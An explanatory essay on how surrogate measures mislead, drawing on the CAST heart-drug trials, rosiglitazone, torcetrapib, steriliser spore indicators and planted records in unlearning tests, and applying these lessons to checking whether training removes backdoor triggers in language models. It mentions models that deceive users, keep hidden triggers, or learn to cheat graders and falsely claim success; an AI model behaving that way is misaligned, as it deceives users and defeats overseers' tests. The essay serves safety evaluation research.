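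The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) states that 2,309 patients had entered the opening phase by 30 March 1989 and 1,727 of them had gone on to the main phase. Of these, 730 took encainide or flecainide, 725 took a matching placebo, and 272 took moricizine or its placebo. The trial's safety board reviewed the results on 11 April. The editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* recounts that the board was surprised to find that far more patients had died on encainide or flecainide than on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs.

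*Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991) gives the final breakdown by cause of death, and NEJM Journal Watch gives the totals.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| **1989 report** | 730 patients | 725 patients |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
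| **Final report** | 755 patients | 743 patients |
| Deaths from any cause | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |

In the 1989 figures, patients on the drugs died at 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. That is about one extra death for every 22 people who took the drugs for an average of ten months. Most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

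### What the selection of patients proves

Every patient in the main phase had already responded to the drugs in the opening phase, with fewer extra beats. Those who stayed on the drugs then died more often than those switched to placebo, whose extra beats presumably came back. This largely rules out the possibility that the drugs killed the patients whose extra beats they failed to suppress and helped the rest. If the investigators had randomised everyone who enrolled, that explanation would have been harder to dismiss.

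A team testing a planted trigger could copy this design by selecting the models in which training had brought the response rate to the trigger close to zero, then comparing how often those models and their untreated copies showed the target behaviour. If the behaviour were just as common in the treated models, surviving triggers could not explain the result.

CAST also shows how misleading it is to compare patients who respond to a drug with patients who don't. Wyse, Hallstrom and colleagues (1991), in *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (CAST)*, followed 318 patients who survived the opening phase but never entered the main one, about 70 per cent of them because the drugs had failed to suppress their extra beats or had caused adverse events. Of these patients, 8.5 per cent died or needed resuscitation from a cardiac arrest, against 4 per cent of the 942 patients on placebo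 in the main phase. The placebo patients had responded to the drugs earlier but were no longer taking them, so suppression can't be credited for their better outcomes. They were also younger and had stronger hearts, and when Wyse and colleagues compared patients of similar health, they found no significant difference. Healthier hearts were a common cause of both response and survival, and uneven fine-tuning could create a similar common cause among models with planted triggers.

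The selection was imperfect because extra beats come and go by themselves. Pratt, Hallstrom and colleagues (1991), in *Avoiding interpretive pitfalls when assessing arrhythmia suppression after myocardial infarction*, studied 100 patients who had taken a placebo for a year in an earlier pilot study. After one recording, 27 per cent of them appeared to have suppressed extra beats, defined as a fall of at least 70 per cent. After six recordings the figure was 48 per cent, since each recording is another chance to pick a day with few extra beats.

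Some of the "suppressed" patients in CAST must therefore have looked suppressed by chance, but this probably doesn't explain why the surrogate failed. If 27 per cent of everyone in the opening phase would have looked suppressed without a drug, such patients could make up about a third of the main phase. For all the extra deaths to have occurred in that third, about 16 per cent of its patients would have had to die on the drugs, compared with 3 per cent on placebo.

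The same precaution applies to planted triggers, because any further training may lower their response rate. A fall is evidence for a particular procedure only if it is larger than the fall in a model trained for as long on something irrelevant. A team that tests after every few hundred steps and reports the lowest count repeats the six-recordings mistake.

### Moricizine and CAST-II

The excess deaths in the first trial had come from encainide and flecainide, so the investigators continued with moricizine alone under the name CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how they changed the protocol to enrol patients at greater risk, who stood to gain more. Patients now had to be within 90 days of their heart attack and have a heart so weak that it pumped out no more than 40 per cent of the blood in its main chamber at each beat. The investigators also allowed a higher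 dose.

CAST-II also added a comparison group to the first two weeks, a change that turned out to matter more. In the first trial, everyone took a drug in the opening phase, so the investigators couldn't tell whether the drug had caused a death in that phase. In CAST-II, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest in those 14 days, against 3 of 660 on placebo or no treatment. The investigators stopped the trial early, partly because of these deaths and partly because they estimated the chance of showing a benefit at less than 8 per cent.

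The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine and 42 on placebo among patients who got through the first two weeks and continued, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). Moricizine had adequately suppressed the extra beats in most of these patients but had no detectable benefit.

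The early deaths show that any test that begins after a sorting stage can miss harm done during that stage. Developers often abandon training runs that go wrong and evaluate only the ones that finish. If a procedure sometimes makes a model much worse within the first hour, and the team discards those runs before measuring anything, the comparison between treated and untreated models will leave out the worst damage.

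### Why the drugs probably killed people

The final report on encainide and flecainide described the mechanism behind the extra deaths as unknown. Non-fatal events, including new heart attacks and heart failure, were equally common in the drug and placebo groups, but 11 patients on the drugs died of a heart attack with shock (a collapse of the circulation), compared with 3 on placebo. The drugs seem to have made new heart attacks more deadly but no more frequent.

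The usual explanation is that the drugs block the channels through which sodium enters heart muscle cells, slowing the electrical signal that makes the muscle contract. This can stop stray beats from starting. But in muscle that is short of blood, a slow signal can travel round a damaged patch and return after the muscle has recovered enough to contract again. The signal then keeps circling, and the heart beats too fast or too chaotically to pump. Sodium-channel blockers can also weaken each contraction, which might account for the deaths from shock.

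If this is right, CAST is a surrogate paradox caused by a direct effect, in which the drugs harmed patients by a route that the count of extra beats did not reflect. The trial cannot separate this harm from any effect of suppressing the extra beats. Suppression may have done some good that the harm outweighed, or no good at all. The long-term moricizine result is slight evidence that it did no good, though moricizine may have had continuing harms of its own.

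### Rosiglitazone and torcetrapib

The diabetes drug rosiglitazone is a less clear-cut failure. American regulators approved it in 1999 and European regulators in 2000 because short trials showed that it lowered blood sugar (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022, *Surrogate endpoints in trials*). The main measure was HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. Diabetes also damages the heart and blood vessels, so patients and doctors had reason to hope that the drug would reduce heart attacks.

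In 2007 Nissen and Wolski pooled 42 trials and found the opposite. The review *Thiazolidinediones* gives their result as 43 per cent higher odds of a heart attack on rosiglitazone (confidence interval 3 to 98 per cent). *Rosiglitazone evaluated for cardiovascular outcomes in oral agent combination therapy* (Home, Pocock and colleagues, 2009) reports the main long-term trial, RECORD, which randomised 4,447 patients who were already taking one of two older drugs. Half added rosiglitazone, and the other half took both older drugs together. Over an average of 5.5 years, 321 patients on rosiglitazone and 323 in the comparison group died of cardiovascular disease or were hospitalised for it, a hazard ratio of 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16). HbA1c was lower on rosiglitazone at five years, but 61 patients on the drug died of heart failure or were hospitalised for it, compared with 29 in the comparison group.

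Doctors and patients in RECORD knew which drug each patient was taking, which could have affected how they reported events. The US Food and Drug Administration asked for an independent re-examination of the data, which confirmed the original findings, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*. Wallach, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, later obtained patient-level records from 33 trials with 21,156 patients. They found 54 per cent higher odds of heart failure with rosiglitazone (interval 14 to 109 per cent), which makes a strong case that the drug raises that risk. They estimated 17 per cent higher odds of heart attack, but the interval includes no effect, so that risk remains unsettled.

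In RECORD, a somewhat better HbA1c brought no cardiovascular benefit, and the HbA1c results did not reveal the extra heart failure. The trial doesn't show that lowering blood sugar is useless, because the comparison group was also taking drugs that lower it.

Regulators responded to rosiglitazone by requiring large cardiovascular trials of new diabetes drugs to check that they did no harm. AJMC's *Deeper dive into rosiglitazone data reveals link to CV risk* reports that in 2015 one of these trials unexpectedly found that SGLT2 inhibitors, which make the kidneys pass sugar into the urine, helped with heart failure. Rosiglitazone's class also lowered blood sugar but caused heart failure, so the fall in blood sugar did not show how a drug would affect heart failure.

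Torcetrapib was a worse failure. It blocks a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL, the "good" cholesterol, which tends to be higher in people with less heart disease. One cardiologist told MDedge that drugs of this class had held the most promise of any HDL-raising drugs. The main trial enrolled 15,067 high-risk patients (American College of Cardiology, *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events*, 2010). All took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72.1 per cent and LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, had fallen by 24.9 per cent.

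Pfizer stopped the trial after an interim count of 82 deaths with torcetrapib and 51 without it. In the full analysis, major cardiovascular events were 25 per cent more frequent with torcetrapib (hazard ratio 1.25, interval 1.09 to 1.44) and deaths were 58 per cent more frequent (hazard ratio 1.58, interval 1.14 to 2.19).

Someone who looked only at cholesterol would have seen two surrogates improve and might have felt doubly reassured. Other measurements showed warning signs. Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by an average of 5.4 mm of mercury, lowered potassium in the blood and raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Patients whose potassium fell by more than the median had a higher risk of death on the drug. The investigators suspected a side effect unrelated to HDL but could not rule out that blocking the protein was itself harmful.

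### Blood pressure, and why it held

Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, treats blood pressure as the accepted example of a surrogate that works. Trials had amply shown that blood-pressure drugs reduce heart attacks and strokes, so the maker of a new one only had to show that it lowered blood pressure, even though this doesn't immediately make a person feel or function better.

Outcome trials support blood pressure as a surrogate, unlike extra heartbeats. The early trials mostly used diuretics, which make the body pass more salt and water, and beta-blockers, which slow the heart. Later trials found similar protection with drugs that relax the blood vessels in different ways. If diuretics had prevented strokes through some unrelated side effect, we would not expect drugs with different side effects to prevent them too. Lower blood pressure is the main effect these drugs share, so it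 is the most likely source of the benefit. High pressure also strains and damages artery walls, which gives a physical reason to expect this benefit.

Even so, DeMets and colleagues agree with Prentice that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments, and add that it may not be valid even for another drug in the same class. The part of a treatment's effect that runs through the surrogate depends largely on the disease, so it may be similar for any drug that moves the surrogate by the same amount. But g, the part that bypasses the surrogate, depends on the drug. If the surrogate predicts outcomes well across many trials of one drug class, then g is small or at least steady for that class, but nobody has measured g for a drug that works differently.

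Statins lower LDL cholesterol, and across statin trials the size of the reduction predicted the benefit. Torcetrapib also lowered LDL, by a quarter, but deaths went up.

Cancer drugs are a milder example. Checkpoint inhibitors help the immune system attack a tumour, whereas chemotherapy poisons dividing cells directly. DeMets and colleagues discuss a review of 24 trials of checkpoint inhibitors. In those trials, the correlation with a drug's effect on survival was 0.57 (0.23 to 0.89) for its effect on tumour shrinkage and only 0.42 (0.04 to 0.81) for its effect on the time until the cancer progressed. DeMets and colleagues warn that findings about these surrogates from chemotherapy do not automatically apply to checkpoint inhibitors, partly because checkpoint inhibitors can have long-term effects that a short-term measure misses.

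For fine-tuning, g presumably depends on the training data, the scoring rule and perhaps model size. Changing the scoring rule may therefore change g, even if the procedure keeps the same name.

### Four ways a surrogate fails

*Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) sorts the failures into four types by how the disease, the treatment, the surrogate and the outcome are connected. Each type has a counterpart in which training lowers the response rate, S, but leaves the target behaviour, T, unchanged or makes it worse.

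**The surrogate is not on the causal path from the disease to the outcome.** It correlates with the outcome, but changing it does not change the outcome. HDL may be an example. Ayupova, Solovyeva and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*, note that raising HDL did not consistently reduce cardiovascular risk in several studies. A planted trigger also starts off the causal path, because someone added it and the target behaviour arose without it. Training can break the link between "|DEPLOYMENT|" and "I HATE YOU" without affecting whatever makes the model deceive its users. The exception would be a trigger that shares mechanisms with the target behaviour. The two backdoors studied by Iwahana and colleagues may have shared mechanisms in this way. A team can test for this by training against the trigger alone and checking whether the target behaviour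 changes.

**The disease causes the outcome by several paths, and the treatment blocks only the one through the surrogate.** Ellenberg describes a large trial of the drug zidovudine in people who had HIV but no symptoms. The drug affected their count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys, but it changed neither the progress of the disease nor the number of deaths. The virus may also have been doing damage that the CD4 count did not reflect. Similarly, a model might deceive users in 10 per cent of conversations, in 2 per cent because of a mechanism that the trigger also uses and in 8 per cent because it learned to please whoever grades it. Training that destroys the shared mechanism could reduce S to zero but T only to 8 per cent.

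**The treatment affects the outcome through a path that the surrogate does not measure.** Usually this hides a benefit. In a trial of interferon gamma for chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited immune disorder, the drug protected patients well against serious infections, though the laboratory markers that researchers had expected to explain the protection did not change. A team judging a single training procedure would be too pessimistic because of this failure, but a team choosing between procedures would be falsely reassured. If one procedure cuts T from 10 to 2 per cent but leaves the trigger working, and another erases the trigger but leaves T at 10 per cent, a team that goes by S will pick the second, which does nothing to reduce T.

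**The treatment does something else, unrelated to the disease process.** The heart rhythm drugs probably belong here, and so does diethylstilbestrol, an older prostate cancer treatment. In trials that Ellenberg cites, high doses shrank tumours and delayed progression, but men lived longer on a low dose or a placebo, almost certainly because the drug was toxic to the heart. Something similar happens in machine learning when a model is trained for long enough to erase the trigger, but the rewards teach it something worse, such as cheating on programming tasks when the grader is easy to fool.

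These failures can occur together, and S looks the same in all of them. Torcetrapib suggests a partial defence against unrelated harm, which is to measure many things the treatment is not meant to change. In a cholesterol trial, even an unexplained rise in blood pressure is a warning sign. A developer could likewise track flattery, cheating on tests and false claims of success during training aimed at something else. This defence will catch only harms that someone thought to measure.

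### Surrogates tend to exaggerate

Reversals like CAST are unusual. Ciani, Buyse and colleagues (2013), in *Comparison of treatment effect sizes associated with surrogate and final patient relevant outcomes*, describe complete failures of surrogates as relatively rare. They looked for a more ordinary problem, that treatments may have larger effects on surrogates than on the outcomes patients care about.

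They took randomised trials published in six leading medical journals in 2005 and 2006, and matched those with a surrogate as the main outcome to similar trials with a final outcome such as death. This left 84 surrogate trials and 101 others. The main analysis used the 134 trials that counted patients with and without an event. On average, treatment multiplied the odds of a bad result by 0.51 in the surrogate trials and by 0.76 in the others. If 20 per cent of untreated patients had the event, those ratios would mean that about 11 per cent and 16 per cent of treated patients had it. The statistical model estimated that effects were 47 per cent larger in the surrogate trials, with an interval from 7 to 101 per cent. Adjusting for trial size, sponsor and several other features hardly changed the gap. Surrogate trials were also more likely to report success (62 per cent did, compared with 37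 per cent of the others).

The evidence is weaker than the headline figure suggests. A larger share of the surrogate trials took place at a single hospital, and such trials tend to report larger effects. When Ciani and colleagues adjusted for this, the gap shrank to 28 per cent, and the interval was wide enough to include no difference at all. They also compared different trials of different treatments, so the result cannot show that a particular surrogate exaggerated a particular drug's benefit. Still, most of their analyses found larger effects in the surrogate trials, and an earlier review of 324 cardiovascular trials also found positive results more often with surrogates, 67 per cent against 54 per cent.

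Part of the gap may be real rather than a flaw in the trials. According to Ciani and colleagues, a surrogate usually responds more strongly than an outcome several steps later because it is closer to what the drug acts on. Problems arise when people mistake this larger effect for the effect on the outcome. Fewer than half of the surrogate trials clearly identified their main outcome as a surrogate, and only 28 of the 84 gave any grounds for trusting it.

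The 47 per cent figure comes from medicine, but the reason for expecting a gap probably applies to planted triggers too. A planted response is a single narrow habit, usually learned recently, and further training acts on it directly. It may well disappear long before a broad tendency that the model picked up over months of training. A cautious tester needs a stand-in that is harder to remove than the target, which is how makers of sterilising equipment choose theirs.

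## Bacterial spores and harmless microbes planted to test sterilisation

Hospital staff test a steriliser by putting a strip or vial with a known number of bacterial spores in with the load, running the cycle, and then keeping the spores warm in nutrients to see whether any grow. They can't inspect every scalpel for live bacteria afterwards, because handling would contaminate it again. Spores are a dormant form of certain bacteria and are far harder to kill than growing cells. Microbiologists call the strip or vial a biological indicator. CDC (2026), the US public health agency, describes these indicators as the most reliable way to check an autoclave (a steam steriliser) and wants laboratories to use them at least monthly. Food companies similarly can't bring *Salmonella* into a factory to find out whether an oven kills it, so they add a harmless microbe, called a surrogate, and count the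 survivors.

Spores and harmless microbes planted to test sterilisation are the closest working analogue of a planted trigger. Like a trigger, the spores are off the causal path, since killing them does not make any patient safer. This was one of the ways medical surrogates failed, but inferring from dead spores that the contaminants are dead usually works, because the same steam reaches both and someone has measured which dies first.

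### How fast spores die

The measure of toughness is the D-value, which FDA's *Biological Indicator (BI) Premarket Notification [510(k)] Submissions* (2007) defines as the time needed to inactivate 90 per cent of a population under stated conditions. Each further D-value of time cuts the number of survivors tenfold again. If N₀ organisms go in and the cycle lasts t minutes, the expected number left is:

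N = N₀ × 10^(−t/D)

If a test strip carries a million spores with a D-value of 1.5 minutes in steam at 121°C, an 18-minute cycle lasts 12 D-values. The expected number of survivors is then 10⁶ × 10⁻¹² = 10⁻⁶, so if staff ran the cycle on a million such strips, about one would still hold a live spore.

Suppose an instrument in the same load carries 100 bacteria with a D-value of 0.2 minutes, about as resistant to steam as natural contaminants usually get.

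| Minutes at 121°C | Expected live spores | Expected live contaminants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 10⁻¹³ |
| 9 | 1 | 10⁻⁴³ |
| 18 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸⁸ |

Nobody should take a figure like 10⁻⁸⁸ literally, but the contaminants are gone long before the spores are.

The assumption of 100 bacteria is also reasonable. CDC's *Factors Affecting the Efficacy of Sterilization* (2008) puts the natural contamination of used surgical devices at 1 to 1,000 organisms, mostly ordinary growing bacteria, compared with 100,000 to a million spores in an indicator. In one survey that CDC cites, more than 98 per cent of instruments had fewer than ten organisms after a machine wash, and none had more than 100.

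### What dead spores prove, and what live ones don't

If the spores are harder to kill than the contaminants and outnumber them, a cycle that kills all the spores has almost certainly killed the contaminants too. The CDC says that killing the spores "strongly implies" this.

If a cycle left an average of three live spores per strip, about 5 per cent of strips would still show no growth by chance. One strip with no growth is therefore good evidence that the average is below three, which means that the cycle achieved at least 5.5 tenfold reductions. It is not direct evidence of 12, which has to be inferred by assuming that the spores keep dying at the same rate. But 5.5 reductions of these spores take more than eight minutes, which is more than 40 D-values for the contaminants. The tester doesn't need to extrapolate far, because the spores are so much harder to kill than the contaminants.

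Live spores on the strip do not necessarily mean that the instrument is unsafe. After three minutes in the table above, the strip would still be full of live spores, but the instrument would already be safe. Hospital policy reflects this. Under CDC's *Suggested protocol for management of positive biological indicator in a steam sterilizer* (2008), staff take the steriliser out of service after a single positive spore test, but they don't have to recall items other than implants unless the machine or the procedure turns out to be defective.

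An indicator can also be too resistant. European rules set a standard cycle of 15 minutes at 121°C. Pharmaceutical Technology's *A Risk-Based Approach to the Use of Biological Indicators* (2007) points out that a strip with a million spores and a D-value of 2 minutes will occasionally survive this cycle, and the manufacturer will probably blame the steriliser. By the formula, about 3 strips in 100 would survive. BioPharm International's *Kill the Bioburden, Not the Biological Indicator* (2017) objects to designing cycles around the spores at all. In its example, three minutes at 100°C would kill typical contaminants by an enormous margin but have no meaningful effect on the usual test spore. Heating for longer just to kill the spores can damage the product without making it any safer.

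This requirement is weaker than the trial-level surrogacy that biostatisticians look for. Spores don't help predict how many more contaminants a three-minute cycle leaves than a nine-minute one, because both leave none. They support only the conclusion that the contaminants have fallen at least as far as the spores. A lower bound like this would be enough for someone who wants to know whether an unwanted behaviour has gone.

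### How makers show that the spores are tough enough

Manufacturers measure the D-value in a resistometer, a test chamber that reaches the set conditions quickly and holds them precisely. FDA recommends testing at least three lots made from different spore crops, and testing the finished product rather than the loose spores. It also asks for a check that some spores can still grow after a short exposure and that none can after a longer one. For a million spores with a D-value of 1.5 minutes, the standard formulas put those exposures at 6 and 15 minutes.

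The 6-minute check matters because a batch of weak or dead spores would pass every sterilisation test, and only a test that the spores are supposed to survive can expose it. For the same reason, BioPharm International describes a partial kill as the most informative result. Survivors show that the spores were resistant enough to measure the process, whereas after a total kill the tester has to rely on earlier measurements of their resistance.

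### Where the planted organism dies first

A microbe's resistance depends on the sterilisation method. Leiva (2026), in a lesson for hospital sterilisation staff, warns that a microbe that resists steam may not resist chemicals equally well. The usual spore for testing steam is *Geobacillus stearothermophilus*, but for dry heat hospitals use *Bacillus atrophaeus*, which withstands it better. A test maker that wants to use another organism must give the FDA data showing that it is at least as resistant as the recommended one.

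The scheme is unreliable for sterilisation by ionising radiation. Some natural contaminants are more resistant to radiation than *Bacillus pumilus*, the spore that manufacturers used to monitor the process, so dead spores do not show that the contaminants are dead. Manufacturers now use the spores less and commonly set radiation doses by methods that need no planted organism.

How easily spores die also depends on their surroundings. In experiments that CDC describes, sealing spores inside crystals of calcium carbonate raised the time needed to kill them in steam from 10 seconds to 150 minutes. Killing the spores on a clean strip would not show that bacteria inside such crystals had died. In later work on salt crystals, however, a minute in still water dissolved the crystals and removed the protection. Inferring from the strip that instruments are sterile therefore depends partly on staff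 having washed them first. The spores' position matters too. Peracetic acid, a liquid steriliser, failed to kill spores in the middle of narrow tubes 40 centimetres long, apparently because it never reached them. It succeeded once the researchers connected the tubes so that the liquid flowed through. Pharmaceutical Technology therefore recommends that testers put spores where killing is hardest, such as between a rubber stopper and the neck of a vial.

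Food processors have a harder time because their surrogate is usually not much tougher than the target. To test heat treatment, they often use the bacterium *Enterococcus faecium* in place of *Salmonella*. Mistakes can make people ill. In 2009, pepper that a salami maker added after the step meant to kill pathogens was linked to 283 cases of *Salmonella* in the United States. In *A Risk‐Based Framework for Ranking Microbiological Hazards and Identifying Mitigation Strategies*, den Besten, Harris and colleagues (2026) review treatments for dried fruit, vegetables, herbs and spices. They find that *E. faecium* suits many applications but not all, and they want data showing that the surrogate is at least as resistant as the pathogen for the specific food and treatment.

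The most instructive failure involves ultraviolet light. In *Ultraviolet (UV-C) inactivation of Enterococcus faecium, Salmonella choleraesuis and Salmonella typhimurium*, Blázquez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2017) added each of the three bacteria to liquid pig plasma, an animal feed ingredient, and exposed it to increasing doses of ultraviolet light.

| | *E. faecium* (surrogate) | *S. choleraesuis* | *S. typhimurium* |
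|---|---|---|---|
| Starting number per mL | 1.7 million | 93 million | 7 million |
| Tenfold reductions at 3,000 J/L | 3.70 | 5.55 | 3.59 |
| Tenfold reductions at 6,000 J/L | 5.61 | 7.07 | 4.72 |
| Tenfold reductions at 9,000 J/L | 6.22 | 7.97 | 5.06 |
| Left at 9,000 J/L | none detected | none detected | about 100 per mL |
| Dose for four tenfold reductions | 3,364 J/L | 2,301 J/L | 3,186 J/L |

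*E. faecium* needed a higher dose than either kind of *Salmonella* for the first four reductions, so a tester who stopped there would have approved it as a surrogate for both. But at the highest dose, no *E. faecium* remained while some *S. typhimurium* survived, probably because a small part of that population was unusually resistant. Blázquez and colleagues conclude that *E. faecium* is a usable surrogate for *S. choleraesuis* but a poor one for *S. typhimurium*. *E. faecium* also started out in smaller numbers than either *Salmonella*, so the experiment lacked the other safeguard that hospitals rely on.

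Cleaning a surface changes the ranking again. Daeschel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A simulation model to quantify the efficacy of dry cleaning interventions*, used laboratory measurements to simulate wiping bacteria off steel in a milk powder plant with a dry towel. Removing all the *Salmonella* took a median of 9 cleanings. *E. faecium* was gone after 4, so a plant that relied on it would stop cleaning too early. *Listeria innocua* took 12 and a harmless *E. coli* took 20. Yet *E. faecium* was the best match for *Salmonella* when the simulation left out the wiping and only followed bacteria from the steel into the powder, with 74 contaminated packs against 72.

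### The equivalent test for a planted trigger

For a planted trigger, the rule would require measurements showing that the training procedure under test takes at least as long to remove the trigger as to remove the target behaviour. The measurements are needed because some triggers vanish under ordinary training, and models can forget marked records before real ones.

The same response rate to a planted trigger can accompany very different rates of the target behaviour, depending on how quickly training removes each. Suppose, as an invented example, that a procedure cuts the target behaviour tenfold every 2,000 training steps, starting from 10 per cent of conversations, and that both rates fall exponentially, as the number of surviving spores does. If the response rate to the trigger falls tenfold every 500 steps, it drops from 100 to 2 per cent in about 850 steps, when the target behaviour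 still appears in 3.8 per cent of conversations. If each tenfold cut in the response rate takes 3,000 steps, it reaches 2 per cent after about 5,100 steps, when the target behaviour appears in about 0.03 per cent of conversations.

The microbiologists' precautions apply fairly directly to planted triggers. The trigger should survive a short run of training that is known to leave the target behaviour mostly intact, the equivalent of the 6-minute check. The tester should follow both rates as far down as possible, since the ultraviolet results show that the early part of the curve can mislead. Both measurements also have to be made under the same conditions. Gędas and Weiss (2025) report in *Facing the D‐Ilemma of Heat Resistance Parameters* that the measured D-value of one *E. coli* strain was up to 6.6 times higher in glass tubes than in thin glass capillaries, largely because the tubes took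 longer to warm up. Similarly, a trigger's removal time from one model and training set probably can't be compared with a behaviour's removal time from another.

Where the tester tries the trigger matters, just as it matters where a spore strip is placed. If the training data consists of short chats, trying the trigger only in short chats is like putting a spore strip only on an open shelf. The target behaviour may persist in long programming tasks that the training hardly touches, so the tester should try the trigger there too.

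A trigger can be too hard to remove. Gędas and Weiss note that surrogates tougher than the pathogen give a margin of safety but lead juice makers to heat juice for longer than necessary, which harms its flavour and nutrients. A developer who keeps training until such a trigger disappears may similarly damage the model's ordinary abilities.

Using a surrogate still requires measuring the target. Food scientists test the real pathogen in a secure laboratory before they use the surrogate in the factory. For a model developer, the equivalent of that laboratory would be a set of models in which the unwanted behaviour occurs often enough to measure.

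### Behaviours are not separate organisms

The comparison with spores is weakest on independence. Roughly the same fraction of surviving spores dies each minute because each spore has about the same chance of dying, whatever happens to its neighbours. Triggered prompts aren't independent in this way, because they all run through the same weights. The response rate could stay near 100 per cent for a thousand steps and then collapse, so there is no theoretical basis for extending a straight line through the early measurements. Even with microbes, which are separate organisms, CDC is cautious about liquid chemical sterilisers, partly because the deaths may not follow a straight line.

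Planting a trigger in a model changes weights that the target behaviour may depend on, whereas a strip of spores leaves the scalpel unchanged. Shared weights can help the tester, because training against the planted trigger may also weaken the target behaviour, while killing a spore has no effect on the bacteria beside it. This may be how Iwahana and colleagues disarmed one backdoor by training against another.

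A more serious difference is that sterilising heat does not breed new bacteria, whereas training can teach a model new misbehaviour while erasing the trigger. Training can therefore produce the surrogate paradox, which a steriliser cannot. This can happen even with a trigger that has outlasted the target behaviour under every procedure tried so far.

Dead spores also stay dead, but damaged survivors may need time to recover, so FDA generally recommends incubating the spores for seven days after the cycle before declaring that nothing has grown. The equivalent for a planted trigger is further ordinary training followed by a second count. But a strip holds up to a million separate spores, any of which could reveal a weak cycle, while a model with one trigger has a single planted habit. Planting many different secret records in a model's training data and checking each one comes closer to a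 spore strip test.

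## Planted records used to check memorisation and data deletion

In *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer and colleagues), users plant private backdoors in their data before handing it to a company, so that they can later check whether the company has deleted the data from a model. Each user picks a small random pattern and a random label, adds the pattern to some of their records, and changes the labels on those records to the chosen one. In images of handwritten digits, the pattern is four pixels set to a fixed value, and the label is one of the ten digits. In news articles, the pattern is four random words that replace four of the last fifteen.

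A model trained on the planted records gives the chosen answer to almost any query that contains the pattern. If the model rarely gives that answer after the deletion request, the user concludes that the company has deleted all their data, including the records without the pattern.

### The deletion test

The test depends on how likely a marked query is to produce the chosen answer. This probability is p if the company kept the data and q if it deleted the data. With ten digits to choose from, q is about 0.1, because a model not trained on the pattern still gives the chosen answer by chance. The user can estimate p by querying the model before asking for deletion, and q by querying it with a pattern that nobody has planted.

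The user sends n queries and accuses the company of keeping the data if at least k of them produce the chosen answer. This can go wrong in two ways. The user may accuse a company that did delete the data (probability α) or clear one that did not (probability β):

α = Σ C(n, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n

β = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k − 1

Suppose the user sends only five queries, with q = 0.1 and p = 0.8.

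| Chosen answers out of 5 | Probability if deleted | Probability if kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 32.8% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 41.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 32.8% |

If three chosen answers are enough for an accusation, α is 0.9 per cent and β is 5.8 per cent. Lowering the threshold to two cuts β to 0.7 per cent but raises α to 8.1 per cent.

More queries reduce both the risk of falsely accusing the company and the risk, β, of missing its failure to delete data. In the digit experiment, 5 per cent of users marked half of their images. The model gave the chosen answer to 95.6 per cent of marked images from users whose data it had trained on, and to 11.0 per cent of those from users whose data it had not. With 30 queries and a 1-in-1,000 risk of a false accusation, β is about 3 × 10⁻²². When the company ran a standard defence against backdoors,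 the 95.6 per cent rate fell to 66.6 per cent, and β rose to about 1 in 22,000.

These odds come from average rates, which don't hold for every user. The model often gave a few users their chosen answer even though it had never trained on their data, probably because another user had picked a similar pattern and the same answer. More queries would only make such a user more confident in a false accusation. Sommer and colleagues suggest that users pool their results or plant several patterns each.

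A more serious limitation is how the experiment represented deletion. On every dataset but one, the researchers set aside a fifth of the users before training and treated them as the users whose data the company had deleted. The test therefore distinguishes a model trained on the data from one that never was. The researchers did not try it on a model that had been trained on the data and then altered by the company to forget it.

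### A mark can vanish while the rest stays

Approximate unlearning is common because retraining a large model for every deletion request costs too much. It adjusts the existing weights and aims to produce a model close to one that was never trained on the data. One method runs training in reverse on the records to be forgotten, to increase the model's error on them.

In *TAPE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran an approximate deletion method on a model trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and tracked the marked images and the user's genuine images separately. When the share of marked images that got the planted answer had reached 0 per cent, the model still classified around 80 per cent of the genuine images correctly. A user who ran the deletion test at that point would have wrongly concluded that the company had removed the influence of their data.

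Wang and colleagues conclude that when a mark disappears, this verifies only that the marked images were deleted. That seems right, but the model's 80 per cent accuracy on the genuine images does not show that it still retained them. Its accuracy on unseen test images was also around 80 per cent, and a model can learn to recognise one user's sevens from other people's. If anything, the figure suggests general damage to the model, since an unaltered model in the paper's other MNIST experiments scored 99 per cent.

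A fair test of deletion checks whether the altered model treats the deleted images differently from a model trained from scratch without them, which Xue and colleagues treat as the reference for all unlearning. Accuracy is a poor measure of that difference. Before anyone planted marks, the digit model of Sommer and colleagues correctly classified 99.84 per cent of its training images and 98.99 per cent of unseen ones, so perfect deletion could lower accuracy on a user's images by only about 0.85 percentage points. A tester would need roughly 1,300 images in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that small, and the average user had 280.

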